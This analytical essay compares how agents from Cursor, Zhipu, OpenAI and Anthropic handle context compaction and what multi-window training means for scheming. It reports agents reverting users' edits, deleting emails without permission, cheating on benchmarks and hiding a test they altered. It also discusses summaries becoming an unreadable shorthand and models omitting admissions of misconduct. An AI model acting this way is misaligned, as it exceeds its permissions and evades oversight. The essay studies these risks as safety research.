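OpenAI does describe one training reward in the system card, for a different problem. Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across a user's edits in the middle of a task. OpenAI added a simulated user who made conflicting edits during training rollouts, and rewarded the model for not reverting them. OpenAI doesn't link this to compaction, but compaction could make the problem worse, because once the early steps have left the context, the model may have no record of which edits were its own.

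There is also limited evidence that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max can work for long periods. OpenAI reports that it worked on some internal tasks for more than 24 hours. It scored 77.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 58.1% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, compared with 73.7% and 52.8% for GPT-5.1-Codex. OpenAI ran these evaluations with compaction on, but the newer model also used a higher reasoning setting, so the scores don't separate the effect of training with compaction from that of extra reasoning or other improvements.

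#### What the harness sends and receives

OpenAI has published more about the harness. Bolin explains that in an early version of Codex, the user had to type `/compact` to summarize the conversation. Codex then sent the conversation to the model with instructions for writing a summary, and later turns started from the reply. The summary was an ordinary message, which a developer could read and check for missing details.

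Codex now compacts the conversation automatically when its token count exceeds a set limit. It sends the conversation to OpenAI's `/responses/compact` endpoint, which returns a shorter list of items to use as the next input. One of these items is encrypted, and Bolin describes it as preserving "the model's latent understanding of the original conversation".

The encryption fits the way Codex handles data. Codex sends the whole conversation with every request, so OpenAI's servers don't have to store it between requests. This lets customers use Codex under an agreement that OpenAI won't retain their data. Codex already carried the model's private reasoning in encrypted form, for OpenAI's servers to decrypt when needed. For customers with this agreement, OpenAI keeps the decryption keys but not the data.

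According to OpenAI's developer reference page *Compact conversation*, the endpoint returns all the user's messages followed by a single encrypted item. A requirement in the user's first message therefore stays in the context however many times Codex compacts. A 20,000-token log pasted in by the user stays too, and takes up space in every later window. The model's messages, its tool calls and their results survive only through the encrypted item, so in a long job that starts from one short request, nearly everything the agent has learned depends on that item.

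OpenAI doesn't specify what the encrypted item contains. "Latent" might mean vectors, as in REMORY, or it might loosely describe an encrypted text summary. The reference page's example lists 438 output tokens for one compaction, including 64 for reasoning. This suggests that a model writes the item token by token, as it would a summary. The example is weak evidence, since it compacts a conversation of only 139 tokens and may be purely illustrative. Cassano and Rush note that vector-based methods are currently much slower than text, which also suggests a text summary.

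The change makes Codex harder to study. A researcher can still compare results with and without compaction, but can't read the item to see whether a failure came from a missing fact or from the model failing to use a fact it had.

#### Notes and search in GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI announced another way to continue a task after the context window fills. OpenAI acknowledges in *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch post for its new flagship model, that each compaction can leave out details, such as why a fix failed. Astra can now keep notes across context windows in Codex, so it doesn't have to repeatedly compress everything into one summary. It can also search earlier windows for requirements or test results that its notes omit. At launch, users had to turn the feature on as an experimental setting, and OpenAI planned to make it the default for Astra within weeks.

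This combines the two approaches from the previous section, written notes and a searchable log. Astra uses both even though OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* developer page lists a context window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input.

OpenAI presents the notes as a Codex feature and doesn't say whether Astra practised using them in training. It seems likely that it did to some extent, because models often underuse such tools without training, as GPT-5.5 did in the MEMENTO experiments. But OpenAI could also have improved note-taking with better instructions in the harness.

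OpenAI still offers the compaction endpoint, and its reference page uses a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in the example. This shows that developers can use compaction with the newer model, but not how OpenAI trained it.

### Claude: learning how much space is left

Anthropic's clearest statement on training and context limits is in its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from October 2025. Anthropic explains there that more capable models reach the limit of their context window more often during reinforcement learning. It therefore trained Haiku 4.5 to be "explicitly context-aware", giving it precise information about how much of the window it had used.

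Anthropic reports that the model learned when and how to wrap up as the limit approached, and to keep working when there was still plenty of room. For example, a model that has used 190,000 of its 200,000 tokens should submit the best fix it has, while one that has used only 60,000 should run more tests instead of stopping at the first plausible answer. Anthropic found that this training, along with other measures, helped to limit "laziness", its term for stopping early or cutting corners, but it gives no figures for the improvement.

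Training for context awareness addresses the failure in the SWE-Master experiments, where the model sometimes ran out of context before submitting a working fix. It teaches a model to finish within one context window, while training with compaction teaches it to continue in the next. Anthropic could use both, but the system card's explanation of context awareness doesn't mention compaction.

Anthropic's developer documentation also lists context awareness as a feature of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which tracks its token usage during a conversation. The same model's context anxiety made resets necessary. The awareness and the anxiety could be connected, since a model that learns to wrap up near its limit might start doing so too early. This is speculation that Anthropic doesn't make itself, and the training it describes for Haiku 4.5 was partly meant to prevent early stopping.

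Anthropic's descriptions of how it trained later models are more general. The training section of the *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic, 2026) mentions reinforcement learning from human and AI feedback, but not compaction, memory tools or context awareness. The training summaries for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 on Anthropic's Transparency Hub (Anthropic, 2026) don't mention these three either. They describe little more than pretraining on large datasets followed by "substantial post-training".

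This omission is weak evidence that Anthropic doesn't train with compaction, because an equally short summary of Haiku 4.5 would probably have left out its context awareness too. Anthropic may train newer models on rollouts that span several windows without disclosing it.

Anthropic's developer page *Compaction* describes a beta API feature that can replace old content with short summaries in long chats and in tasks that exceed the context window. The supported models include Claude Mythos Preview. Support means only that the API can compact a model's context, and doesn't show that the model was trained to work from such summaries.

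Opus 5.5 rarely chose to compact in NVIDIA's experiment, but this doesn't show whether Claude was trained with compaction, because its training harness may have triggered compaction automatically.

### The four systems compared

| System | Statements about training | Statements about the harness | What the statements leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer | Rollouts continue through self-written summaries, and every token the model writes gets the final reward | Compaction starts at a fixed length, and Composer trains in the same harness that users run | The maximum number of summaries, a definition of compaction error, and a public test of the 50% claim |
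| GLM-5.2 | Li and colleagues state that its reinforcement learning uses CompactionRL | Developers can run the open weights in any harness | The settings for GLM-5.2, the share of tasks with compaction, and the gain from it |
| Codex | OpenAI describes GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as "natively trained" to work across windows through compaction | An endpoint returns the user's messages and an encrypted item, and GPT-6 Astra can also use notes and search | The reward scheme, the form of the encrypted item, and whether Astra practised with notes |
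| Claude | Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 to know how much of its window it has used | The API offers compaction in beta, and Anthropic's harnesses have used files and resets | Whether training rollouts continue after compaction or a reset, and whether newer models have similar context training |

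## What compaction loses and how it compares with a longer window

When a model writes a summary, it has to guess what the rest of the task will need. *KVMem* (2026), a paper on running agents with very long histories, puts the problem formally. If C(H) is the summary of a history H, then because summaries are shorter than histories, two different histories can have the same summary:

H₁ ≠ H₂, but C(H₁) = C(H₂)

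Suppose an agent's database uses port 5432, but its summary contains only "database configured". The agent can't work out the port from this summary, which would be the same if the port were 5433. How much the loss matters depends on what was lost and whether the agent can find it again.

### Missing and outdated details

Li and colleagues describe a coding agent, trained without compaction, whose summary listed an old database failure as the current state of the tests and omitted a later test run that had succeeded. The agent kept debugging a problem that no longer existed and failed the task. By contrast, the summary from their CompactionRL model recorded which attempts to write a file had failed and how they had corrupted the source code. That agent repaired the file and completed its task.

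*CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) measures how often agents fail after compaction. The benchmark uses 200 search, coding and office tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts. Each run was stopped partway, one of twelve models summarised the history in about a tenth of its length, and the agent continued from the summary. The agent completed 56.7% of the tasks on average, ranging from 46.0% with summaries by Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro to 68.5% with summaries by Claude Opus 5.

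These figures probably exaggerate the damage in ordinary use. The coding histories averaged only 2,300 to 5,500 tokens at the cut, so the summaries were a few hundred tokens long. The agent also could take only as many further actions as the original run had needed, and a second attempt can take longer even with its full history.

The results also depend on where the information is stored. The table shows average accuracy by how far the run had progressed before compaction. In the last column, the agent had the files from the earlier work but no summary or history.

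| Progress at compaction | Search, with summary | Coding, with summary | Coding, files only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 52.9% | 64.0% | 66.7% |
| 50% | 42.6% | 72.7% | 58.1% |
| 75% | 34.6% | 86.1% | 71.9% |

A search agent's findings exist only in its context, so compaction can lose more of them the later it happens. A coding agent's progress is mostly saved on disk, and early in a coding task the summary didn't help at all.

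When a summary leaves out a detail, the agent often loses time. Among failed runs, those whose summaries omitted something critical repeated finished work 18.2 percentage points more often than the others.

### Dropped instructions

An agent can reopen a source file, but it usually can't recover a user's instruction that has left the context. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an agent built on gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails to delete, and told it not to act until they said so. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in 100 sessions, but in 30 of those sessions it deleted emails without permission after compaction and a message such as "continue".

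The summary dropped the instruction in 75 of the 100 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of those, compared with 2 of the 25 sessions where the summary kept it. The difference is large, although the sessions aren't 100 independent trials because they came from 20 random seeds with five continuation messages each. When the user repeated the instruction after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions. In at least one session, the summary also described the task as deleting emails rather than suggesting deletions, which may help explain why repeating the instruction wasn't always enough.

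Wang and colleagues then inserted similar instructions into long chats, tool-use sessions and research runs. On average, only 17% survived compaction. With GPT-5.4-mini, the survival rate ranged from 6.7% to 98% depending on the material. The rate was lowest in the long chats, but each of these was made by joining about 128 separate conversations, so a summariser might reasonably treat an early instruction as no longer relevant. The researchers also tested 126 constraints from real GitHub issues. Each was in a single coding run, so that objection doesn't apply, and no method kept more than 28.6% of them.

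Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, found much better retention in 44 real sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Of 269 user constraints, 81% survived the next compaction. This rate is higher partly because it includes descriptions of what to build, which Wang and colleagues exclude. Without them, about 74% survived, so most of the gap must have another cause. Stronger summarising models could plausibly explain it, but neither study tests this on the other's sessions.

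Both studies found that instructions about how to work are especially likely to be lost. In the Claude Code sessions, summaries lost 6.2% of feature requirements but 35.9% of instructions about how to work and 36.8% of instructions about what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that models keep the information they need to continue the task, and they can continue without an instruction to leave a folder untouched.

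A harness can avoid much of this loss by storing instructions separately. Wang and colleagues had a small model read only the user's messages and keep a list of constraints, which the harness added to each summary. More than 90% of the inserted instructions survived. Codex's compaction endpoint goes further and keeps all the user's messages word for word.

### Guesses restated as facts

A summary can also add something false. One CompAct-Bench question asks about a girls' school that merged with a boys' school in the 1990s to form a new school with a Latin name. Just before compaction, the agent found Emmanuel College in Australia, which was formed in 1991 from St Ann's and a boys' school, but "Emmanuel" is Hebrew, not Latin. In the original run, the agent searched for another 31 actions and found the right answer, a convent school that became part of Veritas College in South Africa.

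GLM 5.3 Flash summarised the same history under the heading "Answer Identified". The agent continuing from that summary submitted St Ann's, the wrong school, after two actions. Other summaries recorded the doubt about the name, but most agents that continued from them chose another wrong school.

All twelve summaries also included the idea that the school was in a gold-rush town. The question didn't mention gold, but the agent had added it to its search terms, and the summarising models treated it as part of the task. Only two summaries led to the right answer in the runs the paper describes, and one of those runs found a web page that reproduced the benchmark question.

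Summaries that presented an open question as settled preceded 56.7% of the failures in which the agent stopped early, compared with 46.0% of those in which it ran out of actions. This is a correlation among failed runs, and the same summary often had several faults.

### Summaries of summaries

Once a summary omits a detail, later summaries can't restore it unless the agent finds it again. In *Facts as First-Class Objects*, Zahn and Chana (2026) put 20 unusual project rules into a simulated conversation, such as a retry limit of seven instead of the usual three. After one round of compaction, 91% of the rules remained, compared with 62% after two and 46% after three. If every round had kept 91% of the remaining rules, 75% would have been left after three. But the later summaries also had to compress the conversation more tightly, so the test doesn't separate the effect of repeated compaction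 from that of tighter compression. The test was also small, and the researchers who ran it propose a rival form of memory.

Salle and colleagues tracked the same problem in much longer runs on ProgramBench, where an agent rebuilds a program without seeing its source code. The task prompt has three rules against cheating, such as a ban on internet access. Their harness replaced everything, including this prompt, with the summary, so the rules remained only if each summary repeated them. Although the summary request explicitly asked for lasting constraints, summaries omitted an average of 0.92 of the three rules at the first compaction, 1.93 at the tenth and 2.65 at the thirtieth.

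Some of that rise may occur because only some runs lasted long enough to compact so often. GPT-5.3-Codex's summaries omitted 2.73 rules on average, compared with 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6's. At the lowest compaction trigger, the GPT models compacted 15 to 28 times per run, so they probably wrote most of the late summaries. The missing rules don't explain why some agents cheated, because the cheating started before the first compaction.

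Repeated rewriting can distort information as well as lose it. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a mild preference becomes stronger with each summary until the agent acts against what the user wanted. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) predicts that task errors will grow faster than the number of compactions, because a stored mistake also influences what the next summary keeps. A system that can go back to the raw history should avoid this.

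The benchmark scores in Salle and colleagues' study don't clearly follow that prediction. GPT-5.4's results held up after 16 or more compactions, while GPT-5.3-Codex's declined from about the eighth. Saving the full history to a file didn't raise scores, although GrepMem's searchable log had helped with exact recall. The agents' work was already on disk, and the scores measured the finished work, so an agent could forget its rules without losing points.

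### Changing who writes the summary

Li and colleagues tested how much summaries matter by keeping GLM-4.7-Flash as the coding agent and changing only the model that summarised its history. None of these models had been trained with CompactionRL.

| Model writing the summaries | SWE-bench Verified | Summaries per run |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 55.5% | 1.010 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 50.5% | 1.075 |
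| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 49.0% | 1.126 |

About one summary per run accounts for the 6.5-point range, which is 13 of the 200 problems. The best score nearly matches the 56.0% that GLM-4.7-Flash reached with its own summaries after CompactionRL training, so a developer who can afford a second model might get much of the same benefit without training. The lower two scores differ by only three problems, which could easily be noise.

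The experiment doesn't isolate how much information each summary kept, because a stronger model can also solve part of the problem while summarising. The summary request includes important decisions and an optional next step, so the model can suggest a fix. In one CompAct-Bench search task, GPT-5.6 Sol's summary connected two results that the agent had passed over. The agent then finished in 3 rounds, compared with 9 to 30 for ten of the other summaries.

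The strength of the summariser may matter more for some agents than for others. When Salle and colleagues had the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 write the summaries, GPT-5.4's score on PaperBench, a test of reproducing research papers, fell from 0.59 to 0.43, while Claude Opus 4.6's score hardly changed. Perhaps a model works better with summaries from its own developer's models, but this is only a guess because the experiment used three papers, with two runs per paper.

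### Why summaries grew longer in one project

CompactionRL training made GLM-4.5-Air's summaries longer and more detailed, whereas Composer's average only about 1,000 tokens.

Li and colleagues' explanation is that the reward taught their model to keep details it would need later, and a comparison of summary quality gives this some support. Claude Opus 5 graded summaries from 79 problems on a scale of 0 to 5. Summaries written after CompactionRL training averaged 3.52, compared with 3.30 after training without compaction (95% confidence interval for the difference, 0.02 to 0.42). The largest gain was in preserving the task's requirements, while the score for how much a summary helped the agent continue rose only from 3.05 to 3.15.

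But the model also wrote more reasoning at each turn as CompactionRL training went on, and less when the summaries weren't trained. The longer summaries may therefore be part of a general tendency to write more. Limiting their length after training and measuring the effect on accuracy would help separate these explanations, but Li and colleagues don't report such a test.

Composer's summaries may be short because Cursor's summary request is brief, because its harness carries plans separately or because its reward penalises effort. None of these explanations have been tested directly. Cursor's figure is an average length and doesn't show change over time, so Composer's summaries may have grown during training too.

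Length alone is a poor guide to quality in any case, as RECAP's search experiments showed.

### Compaction against a 160,000-token window

A longer window avoids these losses if the model can make good use of everything in it. To compare the two approaches, Li and colleagues also trained GLM-4.5-Air with ordinary reinforcement learning and a 160,000-token window. They tested both models in two setups, an 80,000-token window with up to three compactions and a 160,000-token window with no compaction.

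| Training | SWE-bench Verified, 80k with compaction | SWE-bench Verified, 160k window | Terminal-Bench 2.0, 80k with compaction | Terminal-Bench 2.0, 160k window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 59.8 ± 1.9 | 59.5 ± 1.6 | 21.3 ± 1.6 | 20.6 ± 2.1 |
| RL with a 160k window | 62.8 ± 2.8 | 64.0 ± 0.8 | 23.2 ± 2.8 | 22.1 ± 1.4 |
| CompactionRL | 66.4 ± 0.7 | 61.8 ± 1.5 | 26.2 ± 2.1 | 24.2 ± 1.4 |

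When each model ran the way it was trained, CompactionRL scored 2.4 points higher than the long-window model on SWE-bench Verified (about five problems) and 4.1 points higher on Terminal-Bench (about four tasks). When both used the long window on SWE-bench Verified, the long-window model scored 2.2 points higher. On Terminal-Bench, CompactionRL still led without compaction, but by only about two tasks.

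The budgets also differed, since three compactions give a nominal total of 320,000 tokens, twice the long window. When limited to one compaction, which is closer to an equal budget, CompactionRL scored 65.3% on SWE-bench Verified, only slightly above the long-window model's 64.0%.

Before training, doubling the window from 80,000 to 160,000 tokens without compaction raised the score on SWE-bench Verified by only 1.7 points, so few of its problems seem to need the longer window. In RECAP's coding results, the agent that used compaction scored lower than one with a longer window. At this scale, trained compaction can compete with a longer window, but it isn't clearly better.

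The experiment can't show how compaction compares with a million-token window. Testing that would require tasks with histories of several hundred thousand tokens and a model trained on contexts of that length. Such a model might use old information better than GLM-4.5-Air does at 160,000 tokens, or it might lose track of it.

Salle and colleagues came closer to those lengths but did no training. They varied the compaction trigger from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens for two models with windows of about a million tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Scores barely changed, though the lower trigger caused many more compactions. But GPT-5.3-Codex, which has a 400,000-token window, scored 0.38 on PaperBench with the lowest trigger and about 0.60 with triggers of 260,000 tokens or more. However, they tested only a few tasks and never switched compaction off, so they could have missed a moderate advantage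 for keeping the full context.

### GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, which uses OpenAI's own context management. The adapter compacts long conversations, but compaction isn't the only difference between the two setups.

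The two best scores come from different reasoning settings, but this matters little. At the maximum setting, Astra scored 62.7% and 98.6%. More importantly, the adapter carries the model's private reasoning from one request to the next, while the Standard harness carries over only the visible notes the model keeps.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes an earlier test of the same two changes. The official harness discarded private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping messages, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI reports that compaction added to the gain from keeping the reasoning, but gives no separate figures.

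OpenAI also states that it trains its models with retained reasoning and with summaries when a conversation grows too long. The Standard harness therefore matches the models' training less closely, and some of the gap may come from that mismatch rather than from lost information.

One result suggests that retained reasoning doesn't fully explain the adapter's higher scores. With reasoning effort set to "none", which may leave no private reasoning to carry over, Astra scored 35.2% with the Standard harness and 96.7% with the adapter. Compaction or a fuller record of earlier moves could account for the difference, but ARC Prize didn't test the parts of the adapter separately.

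Comparisons between models can also mix scores from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness.

The gap between Astra's two scores shows that the way a harness manages context can greatly change a model's results. It doesn't show whether compaction beats a longer window, because ARC Prize reports no run that kept the whole history, including the private reasoning, in Astra's million-token window.

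## What counts as one training episode

In reinforcement learning, an episode is the stretch of behaviour that training scores together. It might be one game for a chess program or one conversation for a chatbot. For the long-horizon agents in SUPO, CompactionRL and Composer, the episode is the whole task, because one final reward covers everything the model wrote in every context window. A single window is only part of that episode, even though it starts with a new prompt and ends when the space runs out.

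The length of an episode determines how far ahead a model's actions can affect its reward. Compaction makes longer episodes possible, which raises the question of whether models trained this way learn to pursue longer-range aims.

### Credit for a summary two windows later

Suppose an agent is rewriting a payments module. In the first window it finds that one old client needs dates in an unusual format, and it mentions this in its summary. Nothing in the second window depends on the fact, but the next summary repeats it. In the third window the agent handles the old client correctly, and the tests pass. Training then makes the first summary more likely because of something that happened after the first window's text had left the context. (The training software still has that text, and uses it to compute the update.)

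RECAP (Jiang and colleagues) adds an extra signal for summaries, but that signal stops at the next compaction. So in RECAP too, only the final task reward could give the first summary credit for the date format.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay on models that pursue reward or something close to it, defines an episode as the set of actions that share reward with the current action. Under this definition, one episode can span several transcripts, as in a compacted rollout. A transcript can also contain more than one episode. For example, if an agent finishes a task and then lists its own mistakes for a separate score, the list is a new episode.

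### The episode that training creates

Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) examines whether a model might behave well in training as a way of gaining power later, which he calls scheming. A schemer needs a goal that extends past the episode, so the argument depends on where an episode ends. Carlsmith separates two meanings of the word:

- The incentivised episode is the period over which training directly pressures a model to care about the consequences of its actions. Anything that happens later has no influence on the updates.
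- The intuitive episode is a natural-seeming unit, such as a game or a conversation, that developers reward at the end and choose to call an episode.

What developers call an episode can be shorter than the span over which training shapes a model's choices. Developers might call the prediction of one token an episode, but training also pushes a language model to prepare for later tokens. Similarly, CompactionRL rewards a model's choices for their effects in later context windows, so calling each window an episode would understate how far ahead those rewards reach.

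Carlsmith illustrates the difference with a simple game. Each day, an agent can either take 1 point for itself or give 10 points to the next day's agent. Suppose the developers call each day an episode and reward it separately. Today's agent then chooses between 10 and 11 points if yesterday's agent was generous, and between 0 and 1 if it wasn't. Either way, the agent gets 1 more point that day by being selfish, even though everyone would do better if all the agents were generous.

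Krueger and colleagues tested this with simple agents in 2020. Carlsmith reports that agents trained with a basic policy-gradient method, the family that includes PPO and GRPO, learned to be selfish, but some trained with Q-learning gave the points away almost 90% of the time. Q-learning keeps an average of the reward that followed each choice. An agent that is usually generous tends to inherit 10 points from the day before, so its average reward for generosity can be high. The training therefore encouraged cooperation between days that the developers had meant to score separately.

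### Compaction, scratch files and persistent files

The incentivised episode depends on whether an earlier action can affect a later score and whether training uses that score to reinforce or discourage the action.

| What carries information forward | What it can affect | How far the reward reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries within a task | Later windows of the same task | To the end of the task |
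| Scratch files that the harness wipes after the task | Later windows of the same task | To the end of the task |
| Files that persist into later scored tasks | Later tasks as well | Usually to the end of the first task, but further if the tasks share a score |

A scratch file can carry a plan through many windows, but it doesn't lengthen the episode. In RECAP's coding experiments, each task runs in its own isolated sandbox, where file changes last from one step to the next. The graders test the submitted patch in a fresh sandbox. A note that isn't part of the patch can help the agent finish the task, but it doesn't carry over to grading or later tasks.

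Persistent files are more complicated because they can carry over from one training task to the next. Suppose an agent leaves notes about a codebase, and the next task uses the same folder. With these notes, six of eight attempts at the new task succeed instead of two. Under GRPO, the average reward rises from 0.25 to 0.75, so the advantage of each success falls from 0.75 to 0.25, before dividing by the group's standard deviation. The notes help the later attempts, but the attempt that wrote them gets no reward for this. If writing the notes used up steps that the first task needed, training would discourage writing them.

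This assumes all eight attempts start with the same files. If they don't, some attempts may get a higher reward because of the files they inherited, and training may wrongly credit their own actions. Carlsmith raises a similar worry about the points game. An agent that doesn't know whether it has inherited 10 points may get more reward than it expected, which could reinforce whatever habits led to the good start. He is unsure of the details and recommends checking each training process closely.

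Developers could also deliberately extend the episode by giving one score to a series of tasks. Notes written during the first task would then earn reward for helping with the fifth. Selection between models could create a weaker pressure to prepare for later tasks. If developers trained many agents on a series of tasks and kept the one that did best on the last, they would favour agents that prepared for it, even if doing so somewhat lowered their earlier scores. Carlsmith expects this kind of selection to have much less influence than the training updates, though this depends on the details.

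Anthropic's coding harness and Pokémon experiments used persistent files but involved no training, so they don't show what a model would learn if it were rewarded during training for writing such files.

### Does this training favour longer-range aims?

Multi-window training rewards a model for preparing for when its current context is gone. Carlsmith considers it plausible that models trained on longer episodes will be more used to reasoning about distant consequences and better at predicting them. A schemer would also need to reason about and predict distant consequences.

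Goals don't necessarily come with time limits. Carlsmith gives the example of a model that has five minutes to solve a maths problem, but whose goal may still include the problem being solved after the time is up. Similarly, a coding agent whose goal is only to pass the tests and one whose goal is to keep the codebase healthy for years might submit the same patch and get the same reward. If the sandbox is deleted afterwards, training has little opportunity to distinguish between them.

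If files persist between tasks but each task is scored separately, an agent that cares about later tasks would sometimes spend effort on them and lose reward on the current one, so training would discourage that aim. Carlsmith suggests creating such trade-offs on purpose. But he warns that the method is less reliable once a model understands its training, because a scheming model could make the rewarded choice to prevent training from changing its real goal.

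Developers may also reward foresight directly. Composer 2's training rewards good engineering practice, much of whose benefit comes after the task ends. Carlsmith points out that when people reward an action for its predicted effects, training on even short episodes can produce a model that plans for the long term.

The reward still stops at the end of the task. Training therefore doesn't reward effort spent on later events, and step limits and effort penalties discourage it further. The episodes are also short compared with the time spans of the aims that worry safety researchers. Wang and colleagues' longest rollouts last hours, and Carlsmith observes that even a month-long episode wouldn't directly pressure a model to care about the distant future.

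Skill at handing over work also doesn't imply a long-term goal. A nurse's clear notes for the night shift don't show what she wants for the hospital in ten years. Similarly, a model might write good summaries only because the harness prompts it to and good summaries have led to success. It needn't have a goal that extends to the third window, let alone the next task.

I find the second side more convincing for the systems described so far, because nothing after the task can affect their reward. But longer episodes could matter even if models never care about anything beyond them. Redwood Research argues that a model seeking reward only within its episode is more dangerous when the episode is long, because it has more time to seize control to get that reward. A model that treats its whole deployment as one episode has much more time to do this than a model that gets its reward after building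 one small training environment.

It is also hard to predict where a deployed model would treat the episode as ending. In training, the task ends when the agent submits its work, but in a product the user can reply with another request, and the harness can keep compacting for as long as the conversation continues. The same series of summaries may then span many tasks, well beyond what a single reward covered in training.

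No published experiment seems to test whether multi-window training changes how far into the future a model's aims extend. Li and colleagues, Jiang and colleagues, and Cassano and Rush measure how well their agents solve tasks and how efficiently they use their context. SUPO succeeded with more summaries than it had in training, but this shows only that its skill carried over to longer tasks.

A direct test could adapt the points game. Researchers would train copies of one model on the same tasks, some with a single long window and others with compaction. They would then let each agent use some of its steps to write notes that help only with a later, separately scored task. If the agents trained with compaction gave up more of their own reward to write these notes, that would be evidence of a longer-range aim. The researchers would also need to test the model before this training, because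 it may already have learned from human writing that leaving good documentation is polite.

### Who is "the next assistant"?

While porting Doom, Composer wrote a summary and then continued from it with the same weights and the same final reward. The summary nonetheless lists the remaining work "for the next assistant" and marks the changes to the emulator as important for "the other assistant".

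Composer may treat its continuation as a successor, or it may treat the continuation as itself and be using a common phrase. People write "whoever picks this up" in notes that they end up reading themselves. The phrase might also come from the summary request, which Cassano and Rush don't print in full, or from similar handoff notes earlier in Composer's training.

Other projects put this wording in the prompts. RECAP requests a summary for "another agent" and starts the next window with a statement that another agent began the work. Li and colleagues refer to "the next model" in their summary request, but their prompt for the new window describes it as a continuation of the same session. A model that repeats such phrases may only be following its instructions.

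The reward for a task covers every context window, so it is the same whether the model thinks of those windows as one agent or as separate workers. The difference could matter more between tasks. A model that identified with everything running on its weights might want to help copies of itself with other jobs, while one that thought of each window as a separate worker might not. Researchers could test part of this by giving a model the same summary, labeled sometimes as its own work and sometimes as another agent's, and measuring how often it checks the summary's claims.

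The shared reward also affects whether an agent would report its own earlier misconduct. Suppose it changes a test in the first window so that faulty code passes, then finds the change in the third. If admitting this would lower the final reward, training gives the agent a reason to stay quiet. Redwood Research argues that a model that cares only about its own reward has little reason to cover for another copy if it is rewarded separately for monitoring that copy. By the same reasoning, developers who want honest reports about earlier windows should score those reports separately from the task.

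### Why it matters that people can read the summaries

A text summary gives a reviewer a short account of what the agent will know in the next window. In the Doom summary, for example, Composer notes that its new memory system for the emulator returns zero when the program reads from an invalid address, which "can hide bugs". A reviewer could then decide whether the agent should have changed the emulator at all.

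Readable text also lets reviewers catch mistakes before the agent builds on them. Li and colleagues found that weak summaries sometimes presented temporary debugging changes as the final solution. Others described a task as complete because the tests passed, although the code still violated an explicit requirement. A reviewer with the task description and the code could spot either mistake. An outside reviewer can't check OpenAI's encrypted item this way.

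Training on the final reward doesn't require summaries to be readable by people. A summary affects the reward only through how the same model uses it in the next window. If the model learned to understand a private shorthand, a summary written that way could earn full reward, and RECAP's distortion signal wouldn't necessarily penalise it. Pressure to save tokens could make shorthand more likely.

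Developers can discourage this with a penalty for moving too far from the original model's word probabilities. Li and colleagues set that penalty to zero, as did Jiang and colleagues. Their models still start with ordinary language, and both teams prompt them for an organised account when summarising, so the summaries may stay readable anyway.

There is little evidence on whether training turns summaries into a private shorthand, but what exists is reassuring. Cassano and Rush describe Composer's summaries as human-readable, and the one they print is terse but clear to a programmer. When Claude Opus 5 graded summaries from Li and colleagues' experiments, 11.9% of the scores after CompactionRL training were 2 or lower out of 5, compared with 22.2% after training without compaction. But the grader assessed accuracy and usefulness, not whether a person could read the text easily. The GLM-4.5-Air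 run lasted only 100 training steps, and a shorthand might take longer to develop.

A simple way to test whether training makes summaries harder for other models to understand would be to give summaries from different stages of training to a model that hadn't trained with them. It probably does if the original model keeps improving with its own summaries while the other model does worse with the later ones. Li and colleagues have already shown that one model can work well from another's summaries, at least before this kind of training.

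A readable summary can also leave out something important, so reviewers need the full log too. If developers penalised the model every time it admitted misconduct in a summary, it might learn to leave out the admission instead of avoiding the misconduct. Redwood Research similarly warns that training against signs of misalignment in general can produce models whose misalignment is harder to detect. Developers could reduce this risk by using some summary checks only for monitoring, not for calculating the reward.
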